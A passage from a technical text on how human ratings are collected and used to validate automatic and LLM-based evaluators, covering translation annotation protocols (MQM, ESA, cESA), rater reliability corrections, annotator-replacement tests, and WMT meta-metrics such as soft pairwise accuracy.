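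The Italian sentence from the first section, "Non parliamo italiano", can serve as an example. A rater might mark the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" like this:

| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spanish" for "Italian" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "I" for "we" | Mistranslation | Minor | 1 |
| Exclamation mark for full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The total is 6.1, where 0 would be perfect. Another rater might well consider "I" a major error, which would raise the total to 10.1. With MQM we can at least see what the raters disagree about, whereas with Direct Assessment we would see only two different numbers.

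MQM's drawbacks are its cost and its awkward scale. Judging a segment with MQM can cost about ten times as much as with Direct Assessment. The points lost also depend on length, so duplicating both a text and its translation doubles the penalty even though the quality is the same. For these reasons, WMT's translation contest kept using Direct Assessment, with descriptions added to the scale, after the metrics task switched to MQM.

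ESA (Error Span Annotation) is a compromise between the two. The rater marks errors as major or minor without categorising them, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. Seeing the marked errors should make the score more reliable. For "I don't speak Spanish!", the rater would mark the same three places and might give 25, the score in Lavie and colleagues' illustration. No formula connects the marks to the score. In the tutorial for raters, the correct translation of a German sentence is "The dog ran outside." The version "The dog stayed inside" contains one major error and gets 20. "The walked outside" gets 5, though the tutorial marks only the missing "dog" as a major error. MQM would deduct 5 points for each of these marks.

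In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested the compromise on English-to-German translations from WMT 2023, by 12 systems and one human. Bilingual speakers and translators used ESA, and experienced MQM raters used MQM. Of the 78 possible pairs among these 13 translations, each method put 74 in the same order as WMT's original MQM ratings. The typical rater needed 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, and the MQM raters earned twice as much per hour. The scores that people gave directly ranked systems better than scores calculated from their error marks. Still, the calculated scores fitted the direct ones best when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one, close to MQM's ratio of 5.

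The same experiment shows that absolute error counts can differ greatly between groups of raters. On the same translations and with the same basic method, the original MQM raters marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new ones marked 0.53. Both groups had MQM experience, and they ranked the systems in nearly the same order. An evaluator that predicts the number of errors could therefore look accurate against one group and very inaccurate against the other. Data like these can support a claim about which system is better, but hardly a claim such as "this system makes one error every two paragraphs".

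By 2025 WMT used ESA for most language pairs, but ESA raters judge one translation at a time. They have to reread the source for each one and can easily miss an error that would be obvious next to a better version. Contrastive ESA (cESA) shows several translations of the same document side by side. The rater marks the errors in each and scores each from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, using a scale with written descriptions. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means the translation needs light proofreading, and 20 or below means the text has to be translated again. The rater can also go back and change earlier answers. Unlike in WMT's old rankings, every translation gets its own score, so a system's result is still a plain average.

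*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on English-to-Japanese translations of 97 segments in 38 documents. In the main experiment, professional translators rated the output of nine systems and one human translation, plus two duplicates to test consistency. Two sets of raters each did all the ratings, with one to four translations on the screen at a time. In the table, disagreement is the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation. Stability is the rank correlation between the system rankings from part of the data and from all of it.

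| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement, in points | Stability | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

Rating three translations at once with cESA took 31 percent less time per segment than rating one, and raters disagreed less. They also marked fewer errors, which may explain some of the time saved. A smaller trial with other raters compared cESA with one translation to the old ESA. The new instructions and scale reduced disagreement from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but raters took longer, 167 seconds per segment instead of 151, and stability was practically the same.

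Showing translations together could also distort the scores. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it shared the screen with stronger ones, while its position on the screen made almost no difference. Because translations are grouped at random, this effect should mostly cancel out between systems. The number of translations on the screen matters more. All ten average scores were 1.6 to 6.5 points higher with three translations on screen than with one. The human translation gained 5.8 points and moved from fifth place to third. Scores collected with different numbers of translations on screen are therefore not comparable, and even the ranking can change when scores are close.

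WMT (2026) adopted cESA for its next campaign, so the newest evaluators had to predict cESA scores. Other designs show annotators even more at once. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating translations of near-human quality, had experts rate eight Russian versions of each segment together.

### Which outputs people see

To find out how many ratings a campaign needs, Freitag and colleagues simulated smaller MQM campaigns by resampling their data. They needed 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English to reach a Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the full ranking. For a fixed number of ratings, taking three consecutive sentences from each of many documents worked better than taking long passages from a few. Rating the same sentences for every system, preferably with the same raters, also helped because a difficult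 sentence or a strict rater then affects all systems alike.

Automatic evaluators played a part in most of the steps WMT used to choose its material in 2025. A program trained to predict translation quality estimated the difficulty of every source paragraph. The organisers averaged these scores for each document, kept the hardest documents and removed garbled ones by hand. They did this for news, speech and social media but had too few stories to do the same for literature. Literary texts then got the highest human scores, but because the other texts had been selected for difficulty, this result doesn't show that fiction is easy to translate.

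The organisers next chose which of the 60 systems people would rate, aiming for 18 per language pair. They relied on the contest's early automatic ranking, which included GPT-4.1 as a judge. They took the eight best small open systems first and then filled the remaining places from the top of the ranking. If the automatic evaluators underrate a good system, it may never reach a human rater, and the mistake would then be missing from the data used to test those evaluators.

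The organisers chose which half of the inputs people would rate by using chrF to compare the translations of each source and keeping the sources whose translations were least similar on average. Rating a sentence can't help rank the systems if they all translate it the same way. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, found that this kind of selection beats random choice, and that about 70 percent of the data gives the same result as all of it. WMT used 50 percent, so it may have lost a little accuracy.

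This choice affects how well the judgements can test evaluators. If every system makes the same mistake, the translations look alike and people may never see them, so the test provides little evidence of whether an evaluator catches shared mistakes. chrF also compares only spelling, so it scores "She did sign the contract" and "She didn't sign the contract" as very similar, but may score two faultless paraphrases as very different.

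Difficult and varied material suits a contest, whose purpose is to rank systems and evaluators. The translation company in the previous section instead needs a random sample of its everyday product descriptions, because its target of at most one serious error in 200 published segments applies to those. On a hard test set, its filter might miss a target that it meets in practice, or might be good at catching gross errors in a way that is of little use on ordinary text.

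### Checking the raters

Even paid professionals get tired or careless, and planted errors can help detect this. In the ESA experiment, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words, so that "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Each rater saw both versions within a batch of 100 segments. ESA raters gave the intact version the higher score in 86 percent of cases, and MQM raters did so in 78 percent. However, MQM raters marked the damaged words 76 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for ESA raters. By this measure, even experienced raters miss many blatant errors. The check catches people who click through without reading, but it doesn't show whether a careful rater can recognise a subtle mistranslation.

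WMT dropped planted errors in 2025 because they used up rating time and weren't very reliable. Instead, every rater for a language completed the same control task, a fixed set of translations. If one rater averages 80 on it and the others average 65, that rater is probably lenient by about 15 points, and the organisers can allow for this in the rest of the data. Each segment outside the control task got two ratings, so the organisers can also calculate how much raters agree.

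It also helps to divide the work so that each rater scores every system equally often. In the MQM study by Freitag and colleagues, the strictest Chinese-to-English rater deducted an average of 6.3 points per segment, and the most lenient deducted 3.5. This difference didn't favour any system, because raters scored all ten translations of each document they rated. If the strictest rater had scored mostly one system's output, that system would have been at a disadvantage.

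None of these checks can detect a misunderstanding that all raters share. SummEval's crowd workers agreed well with one another and would probably have passed a control task. To catch this, the control task needs some items that a separate group of experts has already scored.

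## How much agreement human disagreement allows

Even careful experts give different scores to the same output, which limits how closely any evaluator can match them. In Narayanan's study of summaries, the largest judge's coherence scores had a correlation of 0.568 with the experts' average. The less the experts agreed with each other, the better that result is, so we can't interpret it without knowing how well they agreed.

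### The ceiling on correlation

Suppose every rating is the sum of T, the quality that all raters perceive, and a random error. Suppose also that the errors are independent of T and of each other, and have the same variance for every rater. The reliability of one rater, R₁, is the share of the variance in that rater's scores that comes from T. It is also the correlation between two raters' scores, because the scores have only T in common.

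If we average k raters, T stays the same, but the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to 1/k of what it was. Let the variance of one rater's scores be 1, so that T contributes R₁ and the error contributes 1 − R₁. The reliability of the average is then

R_k = R₁ / (R₁ + (1 − R₁)/k) = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. A perfect evaluator would output T itself, and its correlation with the raters' average would be the square root of the share of variance that comes from T:

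Maximum correlation = √R_k

For coherence, Narayanan estimates one expert's reliability at 0.559. Three experts therefore have a reliability of 3 × 0.559 / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.792, and the ceiling is √0.792 = 0.890. Dividing the judge's correlation of 0.568 by this ceiling gives an estimated correlation with T of about 0.64. The same judge would probably correlate at about 0.48 with a single expert and 0.61 with the average of ten, so raw correlations from studies with different numbers of raters are not comparable.

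The correction can also change which task an evaluator seems to be good at. The last column of the table divides the judge's raw correlation by the ceiling.

| Criterion | One expert's reliability | Ceiling, three experts | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.900 | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.594 | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 0.559 | 0.890 | 0.568 | 0.64 |
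| Fluency | 0.727 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.46 |

The judge is best at consistency in the raw figures, but after the correction it is best at relevance, the criterion on which single experts were least reliable.

These corrected figures are probably a little too low. Because the experts had seen each other's first scores, their errors were not independent. Shared errors count as part of T, so the ratings look more reliable than they are and the correction is too small.

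A more serious limitation is that the correction can't show whether the raters measured the right thing. For coherence, the average rating from SummEval's five crowd workers has a reliability of 0.829, higher than the three experts' 0.792, yet the two panels hardly agree with each other. The judge's correlation with the crowd is near zero and stays there after being divided by the crowd's ceiling of 0.911, which doesn't show which panel to trust.

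### A second person as a baseline

The ceiling is the score a perfect evaluator would get. A second person would score lower, because that person's ratings also contain errors. If one expert's coherence scores are the standard, a perfect evaluator would reach √0.559 = 0.748, while another expert would reach 0.559. An evaluator can therefore score higher than the second expert and still be far from perfect. Trained metrics may have an advantage because they learn from many people's ratings, so some of the random errors average out.

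Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, included human raters in WMT's metric rankings. They used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 that more than one group had rated. They treated one set of MQM ratings as the standard and scored both the metrics and the other human ratings against it. A rater who contributed to both sides would have inflated the human scores by agreeing with themselves, so Proietti and colleagues kept only segments for which they could split the raters into separate groups. This left between 145 and 1,065 segments per test set.

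The table shows the ranks of the additional MQM ratings, from best to worst, next to the best rank of any automatic evaluator. The Spanish test set had no additional MQM ratings, so its human entry comes from ESA.

| Test set | Ranking systems: people | Ranking systems: automatic | Single segments: people | Single segments: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2020 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3 |
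| Chinese–English 2020 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| English–German 2022 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 6 | 2 |
| English–Chinese 2022 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| English–German 2023 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 5, 6, 14 | 1 |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 5 | 1 |
| English–Spanish 2024 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

In 2020, people were clearly better than automatic evaluators at judging single segments. From 2022, the best automatic evaluators matched people at ranking systems and usually beat them on segments. People who used a simpler method than MQM often did much worse. For example, on the Chinese–English segments from 2023, raters who gave a score from 0 to 100 without marking errors ranked 22nd.

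Proietti and colleagues still consider it premature to claim human parity. One reason is that WMT's segment-level meta-metric seems to favour evaluators that produce continuous scores, whereas people use a limited number of values. The human ratings may also be poor. On the English–German data from 2023, most of the human entries shared a rank with BLEU when ranking systems, although this may be partly due to chance because the test had only 145 segments.

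The translations may also have been too easy to tell apart. In the Spanish test, a control evaluator that reads only the translation tied with the ESA raters at ranking systems and beat them on segments. An evaluator that can't check the meaning against the source should not do so well unless the translations differed mainly in fluency.

A high rank may also mean that an evaluator has learned the habits of MQM raters. Proietti and colleagues point to a 2024 metric whose developers fitted it to the individual raters and achieved exceptionally high agreement. People who used other methods ranked low, which is consistent with this explanation. In WMT's 2025 data on catastrophic translations, a second human rater still did better than GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The rankings therefore support only the narrower conclusion that the best metrics predict one set of MQM ratings about as well as another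 set does. Harder test sets and a consensus of several raters per translation would provide a stronger test of parity.

### Deciding whether a model can replace an annotator

A developer who wants a language model to take over the labelling needs a yes or a no. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide a procedure for this decision. At least three people label a random sample of items, of which 50 to 100 are usually enough. The test then has five steps:

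1. Leave out one person, say Anna. For each item, calculate what share of the other people chose the same label as Anna, and what share chose the same label as the model. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
2. Calculate the fraction of items on which the model did at least as well as Anna, and the fraction on which Anna did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
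3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's fraction is significantly higher than Anna's fraction minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every person, and correct for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

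Suppose the model does better than Anna on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model's fraction is 0.80 and Anna's is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the model's fraction has to be significantly above 0.65, and it is (p ≈ 0.006). With an allowance of 0.1, it has to be significantly above 0.75, and it isn't (p ≈ 0.2).

The model can thus win even if it agrees with Anna's colleagues less often than she does, and the outcome depends on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested allowance is largest for experts, because their time costs the most, but mistakes may also do the most harm in expert work. It makes sense to fix ε before seeing any results and to explain the choice.

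Uneven labels can also distort the result. In SummEval, the experts gave 89 percent of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral-7B, a small model, passed on consistency because it also gave the top score most of the time, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' across all criteria. Stronger models gave the top score about 30 percent of the time and failed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases. Reporting a correlation next to the test result would also expose the problem.

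The test requires each person to label a few dozen items, which crowd workers often don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item and computes Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and computes alpha again. The default limit on the drop in alpha is a tenth of the distance between the human value and 1, so a human value of 0.60 may fall to 0.56. *AltRA-Test* repeats this on resampled items, and the model passes if the drop stays within the limit in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

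Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, but that figure is optimistic because the best method was chosen after the results were known. Success depended mostly on the task. On one dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, and replacing one label in three with a model's reduced it to 0.61 at best.

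One image dataset also had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results against them. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass against the whole pool of raters but fail within a minority group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

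### More than one defensible answer

Some questions have more than one reasonable answer, but the methods described so far treat disagreement mostly as error. A sarcastic comment, for example, may be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may find both answers correct. Most rating tasks still make the rater choose one.

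When half of the raters answer "toxic" and half "not toxic", each half may accept only its own answer, or everyone may accept both and pick one at random. The data look the same in both cases, and more raters wouldn't help tell them apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover the sets of answers that raters accept only if the options cover every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add a third option for cases where both answers are reasonable.

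Forced choices can also make a good judge look bad. If people and the judge would accept either answer for a comment, but people tend to choose "not toxic" and the judge tends to choose "toxic", they will often disagree even though each would accept the other's answer. Guerdan and colleagues instead have people and judges mark every answer they find reasonable, then compare how often the two groups mark each answer. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges selected by forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected by this method.

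This is the worst case, and the measure favours their method because both rely on the sets of acceptable answers. One toxicity dataset had only forced choices, so they had to guess those sets by assuming that a certain share of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In an early version of the study, the best judge changed when this share rose from 20 to 30 percent. Collecting the acceptable answers from the start is safer. In the early version's simulations, one rating per item on a question with a full set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a question without a full set.

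If the ratings already exist, it helps to separate the items on which people agree from the rest. Elangovan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Correlation*, and Narayanan summarises their finding as a warning that agreement figures make the judge look better than it is on items where people are uncertain. Suppose people always agree on clear items and toss a coin on unclear ones, while a judge gets one clear item in five wrong and also tosses a coin on unclear ones. On the unclear items, the judge agrees with a person as often as two people agree with each other, so its errors show up only on the clear items.

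| Unclear items out of 100 | Two people agree | Judge and a person agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 74 |
| 80 | 60 | 56 |

The judge is equally bad in both rows, but it looks almost as good as a person when many items are unclear. Elangovan and colleagues also proposed comparing the distribution of people's answers with the judge's, instead of using only the majority answer. Guerdan and colleagues objected that a distribution of forced choices doesn't show which answers people would have accepted.

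Splitting items by human certainty doesn't necessarily reveal where a judge is unreliable, because language models may struggle with different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this with 17 open models on SummEval. They fitted a statistical model from educational testing, once to the human scores and once to the language models' scores:

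log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

θ is the summary's quality, ρ is how strict the rater is, δ is how hard it is to get a high score on the criterion, and τ_c is how hard it is to move from score c to the next one. The fitted model predicts a score for every rating. Cong and colleagues call a summary hard on a criterion if its actual scores are, on average, far from the predicted ones.

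The main analysis pools SummEval's two conflicting panels, so a second analysis with only the experts and the seven largest language models is more informative. In the second analysis, the rank correlation between the experts and the models was 0.688 for the quality of summaries but only 0.092 for how hard they were to judge. In the main analysis, 75 percent of the consistency judgements were hard for the models and 51 percent for people, while 35 percent of the coherence judgements were hard for the models and 57 percent for people.

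The 0.092 figure probably exaggerates the difference. A hardness estimate from three experts is noisy, and noise lowers correlations, as it does for quality scores. The language models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Still, the gap on consistency was just as large in the second analysis, so human disagreement doesn't reliably show which of a judge's verdicts need checking. To find those, a developer needs to look at the judge's own errors on items where people agree.

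### Choosing a procedure

The right comparison depends on the available ratings and on the decision to be made.

| Situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Several people scored every output, and the aim is to compare results across criteria or datasets | Report the raw correlation, the reliability and the corrected correlation |
| A separate group rated the same outputs | Rank that group's ratings as if they came from another evaluator |
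| A model may replace annotators, and at least three people each labelled 30 or more of the same items | Alternative annotator test |
| A model may replace annotators, but different people labelled different items | AltRA-Test, if human agreement is at least 0.2 |
| Some items are clear and others are not | Report results separately for items on which people agree |
| Raters find more than one answer reasonable | Add an option for this, or have people and the judge mark every acceptable answer |

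Many datasets have only one rating per item, which rules out all of these except the last. In that case, two more people can rate a random sample of about 100 items before anyone decides whether the judge's agreement is good enough.

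## Measuring whether an evaluator ranks systems correctly

Most developers use an evaluator to find out which of two systems is better, so the system-level test matters most to them. WMT has used four meta-metrics for this test since 2007. Each new one fixed a fault in the one before, but one also reintroduced a fault that WMT had fixed seven years earlier.

### Correlation and outlier systems

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports that WMT used Spearman's rank correlation until 2013 and switched to Pearson correlation in 2014, so that mistakes between nearly equal systems would count for less. Spearman's correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. If an evaluator swaps two neighbours in the ranking, it falls by the same amount whether people scored them 0.1 points apart or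 20.

However, a single very bad system can produce a high Pearson correlation, just as one very bad translation did for evaluator X in the first section. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found an example in WMT's 2019 data, where two of the 22 English-to-German systems were much worse than the rest. The table shows each evaluator's correlation with human scores.

| Evaluator | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
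|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source text, correctly gave the worst system a low score. Its scores for the other 20 systems were uncorrelated with the human scores, but a developer who saw only the 0.92 correlation would have thought it a good evaluator. The outliers also hid most of BLEU's disadvantage against ESIM, a trained metric.

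An outlier can also lower the correlation. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one bad system, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 with it removed. Overrating a terrible system is the metric's mistake, so it would be wrong to report only the correlation without outliers. Mathur and colleagues recommend calculating that correlation as an additional check.

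To find outliers, they use only the human scores:

z = (system's score − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

They drop a system if its z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Suppose six systems have human scores of 80, 78, 77, 75, 74 and 40. The median is 76 and the median distance from it is 2, so the last system has a z of about −12. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, its z would be only about −2, because its low score pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation.

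### Counting pairs in the right order

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed pairwise accuracy, a meta-metric closer to how developers use evaluators. It is the share of system pairs for which the evaluator and the human raters prefer the same system. An outlier system can affect only the pairs that include it, however bad it is. Pairwise accuracy also lets us pool results from many languages. Correlations of score differences would mix incompatible scales, because a given COMET difference may mean more in one language than in another.

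Kocmi and colleagues had human ratings for 3,344 pairs of translation systems from Microsoft's evaluations. They first used all the pairs, then only those whose human ratings differed significantly. The figures are percentages of pairs in the right order.

| Pairs included | Number | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| Human difference significant at 0.05 | 1,717 | 96.5 | 88.2 |
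| Human difference significant at 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2 | 94.6 |

In nearly half of the pairs, the human raters couldn't reliably tell which system was better. The order counted as correct for such a pair is partly due to chance, so many of the apparent mistakes in the first row may not be mistakes.

WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021. When there are no ties, it ranks evaluators in the same order as Kendall's tau, because tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. But like Spearman's correlation, it counts a swap of two nearly equal systems as a full mistake, a problem WMT had fixed in 2014.

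Pairwise accuracy is also coarse. WMT's 2022 English-to-German data had 14 systems and therefore 91 pairs, so accuracy could take only 92 possible values. The 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared all scored between 0.626 and 0.813, with only 11 distinct values among them, and five of them tied exactly.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues proposed and WMT adopted in 2024, replaces the yes-or-no verdict on each pair with a measure of certainty:

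SPA = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |p_human − p_evaluator|)

Each p is a one-sided p-value for the claim that the first system is better than the second. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that it is worse, and 0.5 means the scores favour neither.

The p-values come from a paired permutation test. Suppose system A scores 5, 3 and 2 points higher than system B on three segments and 1 point lower on a fourth, for a total lead of 9. If the systems were equally good, either of the two scores on each segment would be equally likely to belong to A. We can therefore keep or swap the scores on each segment, which gives 16 combinations. A's lead is 9 or more in only two of them, the original and the one that swaps only the fourth segment, so p is 2/16, or 0.125. A real test set has too many combinations to try them all,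 so Thompson and colleagues draw 1,000 at random. They run the test once on the human scores and once on the evaluator's scores.

The next table works through SPA for three systems.

| Claim | Human p | Evaluator p | Same winner? | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.99 |
| A is better than C | 0.40 | 0.70 | No | 0.70 |
| C is better than B | 0.03 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.73 |

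Pairwise accuracy is 2 out of 3, or 0.67, and SPA is 0.81. SPA penalizes the evaluator only slightly for ordering A and C incorrectly, because people weren't sure of that order either. The penalty is almost as large for C and B, which the evaluator orders correctly but with far less certainty than people do.

Suppose another evaluator has a p of 0.45 for all three claims. Its pairwise accuracy is 1, but it could hardly help anyone decide which system to use. Its SPA is only 0.70.

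The useful part of the SPA scale starts at about 0.5, so an SPA of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds. An evaluator with a p of 0.5 for every pair always gets an SPA of at least 0.5. In the 2025 contest, a control evaluator that reads only the source text, and so can't tell the systems apart, had an SPA of 0.509.

SPA has its own weaknesses. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calls it a heuristic, because a p-value is neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one system is better. The p-value also depends on the amount of data. If people rated ten times as many segments and the gap between two systems stayed the same, a p of 0.30 would fall to about 0.05. SPA values from a small and a large campaign are therefore not directly comparable. SPA also penalises an evaluator for being more certain than the human raters, even if the evaluator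 is right and the humans rated too few segments to see the difference.

The permutation test also uses only approximate system scores for BLEU and chrF. It averages segment scores, while both metrics normally combine counts over the whole test set.

SPA has spread despite this. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a contest for evaluators of speech translation, uses it at the system level. WMT used a version of it again in 2026, and *Hy-MT3* reports a top score of 0.924 over eight priority translation directions. The top score in 2025 was 0.849, but the languages and the rating protocol had changed, so the difference doesn't show that evaluators improved by that much.

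### Which evaluators differ significantly

To test whether two evaluators differ significantly, WMT uses another permutation test, which swaps their scores instead of those of two translation systems. The program puts both sets of scores on a common scale, then repeatedly swaps them for a random part of the data, recalculates both SPA values and records the gap. The difference counts as significant if a gap as large as the actual one appears in less than 5 percent of the repetitions. The program checks the result after every 100 repetitions and stops early if it is already clear.

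The greedy procedure described in the first section then turns the significant differences into ranks, or significance clusters. An evaluator's rank therefore depends partly on which other evaluators are included. Suppose evaluators A, B and C have SPA values of 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83, and only A and C differ significantly. A and B then share rank 1 and C gets rank 2, although B and C don't differ significantly. If A had not been included, B and C would have shared rank 1.

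In the 2025 results, COMET-22 and baseCOMET, another team's entry with nearly identical scores, both had an SPA of 0.709 but were ranked 9 and 10. Either the significance test detected a difference of less than 0.001, or the greedy procedure separated them. Either way, their ranks are not a good reason to choose one over the other. The table also compares 45 evaluators in 990 pairs, so some of the significant differences are probably false positives.

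SPA separates evaluators more finely than pairwise accuracy but ranks them similarly. When Lavie and colleagues applied both to the same 2025 data, SPA produced 20 clusters and pairwise accuracy produced 10. Most evaluators' scores differed by less than 0.01 between the two, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 under both.

A finer ranking isn't necessarily more correct, though. Gao and colleagues counted how many of the 465 pairs of metrics in WMT's 2022 English-to-German data each meta-metric could separate. Kendall's tau separated 196, SPA 306 and Pearson correlation 355. Pearson also separated more pairs than SPA on the other five datasets they tested. If separating evaluators were all that mattered, WMT should have kept Pearson correlation despite its sensitivity to outliers.

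### What a difference in scores means

A developer who has chosen an evaluator still has to interpret its scores. If a new system scores 1 BLEU point higher than the old one, deciding whether it is better means checking whether the gap would probably persist on other sentences of the same kind, and whether people would notice a difference. A significance test on the BLEU scores can answer the first question, but the BLEU scores alone can't answer the second.

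Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a gap has to be in each case. They took every pair of systems in the 14 language pairs with references and tested whether the human scores differed significantly. They then fitted a curve for the probability of a significant human difference at each score gap. The curve can take any shape that doesn't fall as the gap grows. The threshold is the gap at which the curve reaches 80 percent. They did the same for significance tests on the evaluator's own scores.

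| Evaluator | Evaluator's own scores differ significantly (80% confidence) | Human scores differ significantly (80% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Claude 4 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.61 | 1.9 |

A gap of 1 BLEU point is thus probably statistically significant, but far too small to give 80 percent confidence that people would find a significant difference. For every evaluator in the table, the gap needed for that confidence is three to four times as large as the gap needed for statistical significance in the automatic score. Researchers who report a "significant improvement" in an automatic score have usually checked only the lower threshold.

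Mathur and colleagues had found much the same in the 2019 data. When the BLEU gap between two systems was significant but smaller than 3 points, human judgments showed no significant difference in more than half of the cases. Even when the gap was between 3 and 5 points, they showed none in about a quarter. Conversely, people preferred one system in half of the pairs for which the BLEU gap was not significant.

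The three language models in the table received the same prompt and scored on the same scale from 0 to 100, yet a 2-point lead is above the human threshold for DeepSeek V3 and only a third of the threshold for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may spread its scores more widely, so this difference doesn't show that DeepSeek V3 is the better judge. It does show that one evaluator's threshold can't be used for another.

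The thresholds also depend on the language pair. When WMT calculated them separately for each pair in 2024, the human threshold for BLEU was 5.4 points for English to German and 11 for English to Spanish. The figure of 3.0 averages over such differences.

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) uses a looser standard, which is how often an evaluator and people prefer the same system at a given score gap. By that standard, a 2.34-point gap in BLEU corresponds to 80 percent agreement. It makes sense that this figure is lower, since people may prefer a system without the difference being significant. Lavie and colleagues stress that their thresholds aid intuition and don't replace significance tests or human evaluation.

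### A leaderboard of chat models

The same procedure works for chat models. Suppose a company ranks six of them by the average score that an LLM judge gives their answers to 500 prompts. To test the judge, the company has people rate all six models' answers to 200 of the prompts, chosen at random. For each of the 15 pairs of models, it runs the permutation test on those 200 prompts, once with the human scores and once with the judge's. Each test swaps the two models' scores within a prompt. The average credit over the 15 pairs is the judge's SPA. If the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the company can swap which model won.

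However, six models is a small sample. In the German-to-English data from 2019, BLEU's Pearson correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems that people ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four. Three of the systems are in both groups, so a real change in BLEU's accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference. When there are so few systems and they are similar in quality, the correlation is mostly noise. Counting the pairs that a judge orders correctly doesn't solve this problem, because a judge that guesses will still put three models in the same order as people one time in six.

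A bad model also makes the test easier, even with pairwise measures. If one of the six chat models is terrible, a judge that recognises only that model and guesses the rest will get its 5 pairs right and, on average, half of the other 10, for a pairwise accuracy of 0.67. With only four models, the same judge averages 0.75. The company should therefore also calculate the result without the outlier, as Mathur and colleagues recommend for correlations.

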